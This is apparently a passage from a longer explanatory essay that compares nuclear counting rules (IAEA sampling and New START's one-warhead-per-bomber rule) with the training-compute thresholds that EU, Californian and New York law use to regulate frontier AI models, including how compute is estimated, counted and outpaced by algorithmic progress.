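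The practical reason for keeping the figures is cost. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states.

The agency's sampling formula shows where some of the extra work would come from:

containers to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the highest chance of missing a theft that inspectors will accept, and D is the number of containers a thief must take material from to get a significant quantity. In an invented example, a store has 1,000 containers of 2 kg each, and β is 50%. If a significant quantity is 8 kg, a thief must empty four containers, and inspectors need to check 160. At 4 kg, he must empty two, and they need to check 293. At 1 kg, he needs only half of one container, and they need to check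 500. They would also need more precise instruments, because a half-empty container is harder to detect than an empty one.

With a lower significant quantity, the error at the 8-tonne plant would still be 80 kg, but it would equal 20 or 80 significant quantities instead of ten. The lower figure would reflect the risk more accurately, but the IAEA would miss its goal by a wider margin.

### One bomber, one warhead

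The IAEA's rates are approximations that better physics could in principle improve. But the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia agreed on in 2010, used a rate that almost nobody thought described the weapons. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Warheads on long-range missiles counted individually, and inspectors could examine a missile to see how many it carried. Each nuclear-armed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although the maximum load is 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

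Counting the actual load would not have worked for bombers. Neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on board its aircraft (Pifer, *New START*, 2010), so an inspector who looked inside would have found none. Both countries store the weapons in bunkers, often at the same base as the bombers. American officials wanted to count them there, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the bunkers, according to Kristensen (2010), an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. The compromise was to count each bomber as one warhead, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010).

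American negotiators also had an older reason to accept a low number. Bombers take hours to reach a target, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defences, so they are less suited than missiles to a surprise attack. For about 40 years, Pifer writes, American governments had argued that weapons on bombers should count for less. The 1991 START I treaty already counted bombers without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead each, and counted the others as carrying fewer warheads than they could. On this view, the low number partly reflects a judgement that bombers are less dangerous, though that does not explain why it should be one instead of, say, four.

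The rule overcounts or undercounts depending on what "deployed" means. If it means loaded on an aircraft, the true number was normally zero, and the treaty's count was one too high for each bomber. If it includes weapons stored at the bomber's base, the treaty's count left out most of them.

### What the rule did to the totals

Kristensen took the wider meaning and applied the new rule to the forces of early 2010.

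| | Estimated warheads | Counted under the rule | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

The rule left out about a fifth of the American warheads and a third of the Russian ones. The 1,310 uncounted warheads outnumbered the combined arsenals of Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan.

Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen 10 or 12, closer to what a bomber typically carried. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* puts the American force at 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s, or 60 bombers. If the rule left out 450 weapons, those bombers had about 510, or 8.5 each. A rate of 12 would have overstated the American total by about 210, still a smaller error than 450. Any fixed number would have been wrong for some bases, but one weapon per bomber was far below the average.

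The rule also changed the two countries' incentives. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases, and it had been moving large numbers of them to central depots. Under New START it gained nothing by moving them, because only the aircraft counted. The low bomber count also left room under the limit for a country to put more warheads on its missiles.

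In theory, this made the new limit looser than the old one, which allowed up to 2,200 warheads. A country with 60 bombers could have had 1,490 warheads on missiles and, at 16 to 20 weapons per bomber, another 960 to 1,200 at its bases. The total could have reached 2,690 under a limit of 1,550. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* attacked the rule as much more permissive than the Moscow Treaty, which it said counted every warhead at a bomber base.

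This comparison is less damaging than it looks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Russia, unlike the United States, did not treat weapons at bomber bases as deployed under the Moscow Treaty. That treaty also had no verification provisions, so neither country could have shown that the other was over the limit. Under New START, anyone could at least work out the largest number of weapons that the counting rule might be leaving out, because satellites can count bombers, both governments knew roughly what each type could carry, and neither country could have more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers altogether.

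Earlier negotiators had accepted errors in the other direction. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, even if the missiles carried fewer. The treaty's last data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 warheads for the United States, which actually had about 2,200, according to Pifer. It listed almost 3,900 for Russia, while most analysts thought Russia had 2,600 to 2,700. New START corrected this with inspections, but it deliberately counted every warhead on a long-range missile as nuclear, even conventional ones, because telling them apart would have required far more intrusive inspections.

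The two countries extended New START for five years in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the reference entry *New START*, so its limits and counting rules no longer bind either country. Analysts can still count bombers in satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The count of warheads on missiles was New START's most accurate figure, and it was also the one that depended most on the treaty's inspections.

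## Training compute as a legal trigger

Several legislators who want to regulate the most powerful AI models have chosen to identify them by training compute, counted in operations (FLOP). They have no material to weigh as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, 8 kg of which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Once a model's training compute passes a set amount, its developer has legal duties, such as assessing the model's dangers or publishing a safety plan. The European Union's main compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California has one at 10^26.

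### Why regulators count operations

A finished AI model is a file that people can copy, share or steal, and running one copy takes relatively few chips. A regulator who waits until people are using a dangerous model will miss many of its users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) concludes that governments need to regulate the development of models as well as their use, and that computing power is the easiest input to regulate.

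Large training runs are hard to hide. They use thousands of chips in data centres that can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the owners need permits and a large electricity supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest kind, those above 100 megawatts of power capacity, existed in 2023. They concede that someone could build one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal whether its owner trains models there, or which ones.

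Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. But nobody can take back an algorithm after it is published. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Chips are easy to count, and each type has a known speed. Researchers' skill has no standard unit, so a regulator who tried to judge a laboratory by it would have little to use except figures like citation counts.

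The chips also come from very few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Taiwan's TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. A government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands of buyers, much as Spanish officials could watch one mercury mine instead of every refinery. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and don't rate any of the other inputs they consider (data, algorithms and talent) "high" on any of them.

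The argument is strongest for chips, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Inspectors can physically find chips, but training compute is the total number of operations those chips performed over several months, which can be established afterwards only from records. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that measuring a model's training compute is a separate task from measuring hardware, and that the methods for it are not fully standardised.

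In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, and commissioned a study of AI policy. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gives a mixed assessment of compute as a legal trigger. The main advantage is that a developer has to budget for compute before training starts, so it can know in advance that a law will apply. Test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a rule about how to handle training data, for example. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it.

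However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that text, image and video models use very different amounts of compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Compute also doesn't show how many people will use a model or what for. Developers now use more of their compute to run models after training, which a training threshold does not cover. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should never use a compute threshold alone, but that it may work as an easy first filter to identify models that need a closer look. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, takes the same view and calls such thresholds a useful "pre-screen".

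A filter can be somewhat inaccurate if a better test follows. It is therefore more like the IAEA's significant quantity, which helps inspectors plan where to look, than the New START rule for bombers, which determined the final count.

### Two ways to count the same training run

One method starts from the model and its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers split text into pieces called tokens, each about four characters long in the English text that Meta used to test its Llama 3 models. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition with every parameter, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

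The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Meta published enough figures to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, which matches the total the team reports.

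For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. Nvidia puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The Llama team reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Multiplying these figures gives 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, 10% to 25% more than the first method's estimate.

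Part of the gap arises because the factor of six leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. Nvidia's more detailed figure for this model is 2.17 × 10^16 operations per training passage. For passages of 8,192 tokens, that is 2.65 trillion per token instead of 2.43 trillion, which raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25. The hardware figure may also be too high. The Llama team lists over 400 interruptions to training, many of them from faulty chips, and the other chips may have logged hours while they waited. The chip-hours may also include later training stages, while the token count covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

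The two methods' estimates differ by much more for the smaller models in the same family. The table gives totals in units of 10^24 operations, with 15 trillion tokens assumed for the two smaller models.

| Model | From parameters and tokens | From chip-hours, at 38–43% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 | 9.5–10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9 | 41.7–47.2 |

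The European threshold is 10 in these units. The first method puts the 70B model well below it, but by the second the model could fall on either side. The utilisation range comes from the 405B model, and the smaller models may have used their chips less efficiently. If the 70B model's true total was 6.3, its utilisation was about 25%. An outsider who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed the larger model's utilisation could therefore wrongly conclude that Meta had crossed the threshold.

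Both methods can also go wrong in other ways. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit training run doubles the estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. Counting only the active parameters, training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is about thirty times too high and four times the European threshold.

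### The thresholds in law

The United States set the first national threshold in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, which is still in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though it can argue that the model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. As Bommasani and colleagues describe, the European Commission can also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models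 below the threshold.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on applying these rules. They add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose and brings some basic duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 operations to change the model, enough to train a new one above the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming its legal provider.

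Developers can use either counting method under the guidelines, which accept an error of up to 30%. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B agree within that margin, but those for the 70B model do not.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers who have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must publish some information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

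New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million, and later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Bommasani and colleagues report that Illinois policymakers were considering a bill in 2025 that would require published safety protocols and yearly outside audits.

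| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Type of output | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Developer can contest it | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Size of developer | From January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in 2025 |

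The thresholds are far enough apart to cover very different groups of models. Of the 15 openly available models whose compute *UberWeb* estimates, ten exceed 10^23 operations and none exceeds 10^25. Qwen3-8B used the most, at 1.7 × 10^24. Most of the 15 are small models chosen for comparison with the paper's own, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all models each law covers. The 10^23 threshold is low enough that even a model with 1.7 billion parameters exceeds it after training on enough text. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European systemic-risk threshold but less than half of California's.

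None of the thresholds includes the compute used to run a model after training. Ansari notes that the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach do not mention it.

### Who reports the number, and who could check it

In Europe and California, developers calculate their own training compute. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that supplies false ones, but it has no independent measurement of the total.

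The Commission is in a weaker position than the British window-tax assessor, who could count windows from the street, because it relies on companies to report their own training compute. Bommasani and colleagues warn about letting a company alone decide whether a law applies to it. They cite a study of an earlier New York law on AI, which found that many companies had not complied and that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the law required them to.

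An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has can at least set an upper limit on its training compute. A company with 300 H100s could not reach 10^25 operations in a year, even if every chip ran nonstop at its full 16-bit speed. The limit is much less useful for a large company. Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed, above California's threshold, although training the model used only about 4 × 10^25. An outsider therefore can't conclude from the number of chips alone that a large developer has trained a model above the threshold, because it may have split its chips among several models or used them to answer customers' questions.

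The American order had a second trigger that avoided some of these problems. It required companies to report any large cluster of connected chips with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second, whatever they used it for. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could have checked such a report by visiting the building.

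Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose bills provide a second record of how long the chips ran. These companies charge by the hour, so they have no reason to understate the time. Comparing their bills with a developer's declaration would be like comparing Hong Kong's export records with China's import records. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies should keep such records for regulators and help verify them. However, a bill shows only chip-hours, so someone still has to estimate utilisation and decide which hours belonged to which model. Developers that own their data centres, as Meta does, have no such bills.

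Compute is therefore only partly resistant to concealment. A company would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but it could much more easily report a false number, or an accurate number for only part of the work.

### Which operations belong in the total

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a joint article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. So counting the rest made little difference. Developers now use far more compute outside pre-training, and much of it improves the final model.

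Developers may, for example, use one model to write training text for another. Epoch AI estimates that writing such text for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. The EU's rules count this compute, but the American order did not. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance but used only 3% as much training compute. Its total is far higher if the count includes the larger model's training. Developers may also train reward models, which grade another model's answers so that the other model can learn from the grades. According to Epoch AI, the current rules do not count this training at all.

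A developer near a threshold has a reason to count its compute as narrowly as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to make that harder.

The most important step is to count all the computing a developer uses in a project, including for trial versions it later discards, text it generates for training, and any larger model it trains for the new one to imitate. Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. They say the figure left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned.

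They allow two exemptions. A developer need not count the compute behind models and data that others have released for free, because it often cannot find out the amount and everyone else has access to them too. The first exemption would let a company publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the total for the finished one, so regulators might still count anything that the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. The second exemption covers work that only makes a model safer, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data or testing for threats to national security. Counting that work would penalise developers for doing it. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in writing.

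An invented project shows how much the rules can matter. The figures are in units of 10^24 operations.

| Work | Amount | Narrow count | Casper and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discarded trial version | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
| Generating training text | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 0.3 | – | – |
| Another company's free model, used to sort data | 3.0 | – | – |
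| Total | 14.3 | 7.5 | 11.0 |

The same project is a quarter below a threshold of 10^25 by one count and a tenth above it by the other, even if the developer and regulator report every number correctly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended something closer to the narrow count, which excludes discarded versions. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole. One argument for the narrow count is that a discarded version contributes no parameters to the final model, but developers often train several versions in order to keep the best, and the discarded ones help them find it.

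Even an honest developer can't know some amounts. For example, a company that pays to use a competitor's model can't see how many operations each answer took. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, as accountants do when they value an asset that nobody has recently sold. The developer would have to explain each estimate in an itemised report that auditors can check. The regulator would still lack an independent measurement, but it could investigate a false entry on a specific line more easily than a single false total.

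They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the law. Paying people to write training data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating it by machine is cheap but uses a lot of compute. A developer that switches methods to stay below one threshold therefore moves closer to the other. New York's original bill lacked this safeguard because it required a model to exceed both its cost and compute thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below either one.

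Finally, Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The British government had to keep raising its licence fee on stills as distillers learned to run them faster. Compute thresholds need revising for a similar reason, because developers keep getting more capability from each operation. But training a large model takes months, and a company that began below the threshold could finish above it without having changed its plans if the rules change in the meantime.

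### Regulating developers instead of models

Many of these disputes arise because the law has to assign each operation to a particular model. Epoch AI suggests that regulators could instead apply rules to whole organisations, which would make the exact definition of each kind of compute less important. A company that trains a large model and then a small one to imitate it would be covered regardless of which model the compute is assigned to.

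Casper and colleagues note that developers often release several versions of a model that differ only in a little fine-tuning. Testing each version separately may waste effort, so they say policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families".

Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. But a threshold based on staff or revenue could cover a huge bank or car maker that is only experimenting with AI.

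These are good objections to headcount and revenue, but they are weaker against a measure of how much AI work a company does. A law could cover any developer whose total AI computing in a year exceeded some amount. This would leave out the car maker and include a small, heavily equipped laboratory. It would also be easier to check, since an inspector would need to know how many chips the company owned or rented but not which model each had worked on. But running models uses the same chips as training them, so a company with a popular chatbot built on someone else's model could cross the threshold without training anything. Regulators would still need a way to tell the two uses apart.

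California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than a set amount of compute, and it imposes heavier duties on those with higher revenue. This spares start-ups the heavier duties, but it leaves the gap that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and not have to publish a plan for managing its catastrophic risks.

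## Why equal amounts of training compute do not mean equal capability

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). A law that counts only operations would treat them alike, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Any compute threshold relies on a conversion rate from operations to capability. That rate depends on the stage of training, how much the model learned from other models, and the quality of its algorithms and data. Users can also raise a model's capability after training by using more compute for each answer.

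### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Hooker (2024) explains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model learns the common patterns in its text early in pre-training, so most of the compute in a larger run goes into learning rare ones. Adding 10% more compute to a long pre-training run therefore changes very little.

Reinforcement learning comes later and is much more selective. The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model already knows most of the mathematics it needs, so the compute goes into teaching it to use that knowledge well. It also learns to write out long working before it answers, which uses more compute each time someone asks it a question.

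Epoch AI compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

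These are Epoch AI's best guesses. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1-high's compute and may not have built the model from GPT-4o. Some of the improvement comes from o1-high taking longer on each answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the scores come from the same model at two points in its training. When reinforcement learning began, it scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. After 8,000 steps, it scored 71%. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

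Suppose two developers each train a model with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The first uses all of it for pre-training. The second uses 8 × 10^24 for pre-training and a fifth as much, 1.6 × 10^24, for reinforcement learning. The second model would probably be far better at mathematics. Both of Epoch AI's cases use the kind of question that models practise during reinforcement learning, so the difference might be much smaller for abilities that are hard to mark automatically.

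Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The faster rate can't continue for long, because reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up within five months and would soon need more chips than any developer has. Returns will presumably fall as developers use more compute for it, so a conversion rate measured on o1-high may not hold for later models.

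### Compute spent on other models

In ordinary pre-training, a model is trained to predict only the token that actually came next. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model gives the "student" a probability for every possible next token, so each example carries more information. The student's ability then depends on the compute used to train it, to train the teacher, and to produce the teacher's probabilities. Current policies typically count only the first, according to Epoch AI.

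If a student model needed 3% of its teacher's training compute, as DistilBERT did, a student of a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need 1.5 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the European threshold. DistilBERT is a small, early model, so the ratio may not hold for larger, newer ones. Distillation is now common, however. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a larger one, Behemoth.

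GPT-4o, a stronger model from a different company, wrote training text for Microsoft's phi-4. Even if Microsoft counts the compute GPT-4o used to write that text, much of the text's quality came from compute OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4o. Kimi K2's developers went further and had models create entire practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking rules. It is unclear how much of that compute the counting rules cover.

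Reward models can also use a lot of uncounted compute. A short program can check arithmetic, but many other tasks need a reward model, and developers may have to generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier".

A full count of all this work would be fairer but still not a reliable estimate of capability. Epoch AI points out that nobody has a good understanding of how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. A better reward model, for instance, may make every later step of reinforcement learning more productive.

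### The falling compute needed for a given capability

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a developer needs a third as much compute as it would have needed a year earlier.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: a halving of the required compute every eight months, or 2.8× a year; a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and about 3× from the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The eight-month figure comes from a study of pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress in reasoning.

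*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of capability. Its main estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Comparing individual models directly gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes that method as quite unreliable.

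The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the least compute that any model had used to reach that score, then measures how quickly this minimum fell. The median across score levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Results for single levels range from 2× to almost 30,000×. The author expects about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

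This catch-up rate includes distillation and reasoning training, and it measures how little training compute followers need to match what a leader has already built. That makes it more relevant to a regulator worried about small developers, though it may be too high. One commenter on the post objected that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference.

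The choice of rate matters a great deal after only two years. Suppose a certain capability needs 10^25 FLOP today:

| Yearly gain | Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Combined benchmark scale | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls by only 3× a year, a model as capable as one at the European threshold could be almost ten times below it within about two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same rate in hardware terms, saying that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. It also estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year. Together, these two trends would cut the cost of training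 such a model by nearly 4× a year.

The last two rows are only a rough guide, because efficiency gains seem to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older design for language models, with the transformer, the basis of current models. In its experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. For the largest models of 2023, the paper estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360× over a decade, or roughly 2.3× a year. At 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× that better hardware would have delivered over the same decade.

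Almost all of the 3,360× comes from the transformer and a discovery about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a few good ideas to ever larger models. A developer with 100 times less compute would then get a smaller benefit from the same methods. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for large models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

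Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the rest. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. Now they select and process text carefully, and often have models write it for the specific tasks they want to improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that improvements in all training methods together raise efficiency about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. New algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a gain that large, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

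### Capability added after training

Regulators add up training compute when training ends, but a finished model can still become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a certain programming task 5% of the time and a test shows which attempts succeed. Making 50 independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, without any more training compute.

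Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of inference. But extra attempts don't help much if the model never finds the right answer or nobody can recognise it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that someone with a GPT-4-level model and 100,000 times the usual inference compute could make good use of most of it, because gains level off until researchers find ways past each plateau.

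Tools make a model more capable with almost no additional compute. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, connects a Claude model to programming tools, which make the model much better at writing software. Hooker also points to systems that search a database or accept whole books along with a question. A model whose parameters contain little information about dangerous pathogens could read about them when asked.

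*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects to adding inference compute to the legal total, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how someone used it. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers briefly and above it when it works on a problem for a week, possibly on someone else's computer. Developers can't declare that total before training.

A model is trained once, but inference takes compute for every answer. Someone who makes up for a weaker model with a thousand attempts per question therefore needs a thousand times as many chip-hours to serve the same number of people. This makes it harder to deploy such a system widely, though it wouldn't stop a group that needed only a few good answers.

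### Hooker's objection and the defence of thresholds as a filter

Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk. She said that the relation between compute and capability is changing too quickly, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 as its threshold instead of some other number. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but they are much worse at predicting when it will be able to do something dangerous. The amount of compute also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training.

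Some of her evidence compares models by size rather than by training compute. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that the best score for models under 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But a small model can take as much compute to train as a much larger one. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training 80 billion on 1.5 trillion. So the comparisons show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from training small models with more compute.

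Her example from biology is more direct. The revoked American order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to mean more capability, and capability is only one influence on risk, so there is error at each step. They answer Hooker that a threshold only has to select models for closer scrutiny, after which tests and risk assessments can determine what the developer must do. They compare this to the European rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users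 must assess their risks, because having many users is a reason to check a platform for harm but doesn't prove that it is harmful.

They also consider compute difficult to game, because a developer with given algorithms can't use less of it without making its model worse. If a better algorithm lets the developer use less, they regard that as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters when deciding whether to punish a company, but a regulator trying to find dangerous models would miss them whether the drop in compute came from evasion or progress.

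The defence works well against the charge that thresholds catch harmless models, since the only result is some unnecessary testing. It is much weaker when a threshold misses a dangerous model, because that model never receives the closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler thought this would remain manageable. They expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, and considered it unlikely that training after pre-training would let models "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more compute. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, apart from one small robotics model, at most 14%. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning has since added about 20%.

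### Do the most capable models still use the most compute?

Among leading models, more training compute no longer reliably means greater capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and suggests that OpenAI may have needed GPT-4.5 to make GPT-5. If so, the total for GPT-5 alone excludes much of the compute needed to produce it.

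This reversal hardly weakens the filter. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have used a tenth as much and still been at twice the European threshold. GPT-5 could have fallen below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but that law covers developers who have trained any model above that threshold, so GPT-4.5 would have been enough for it to cover OpenAI.

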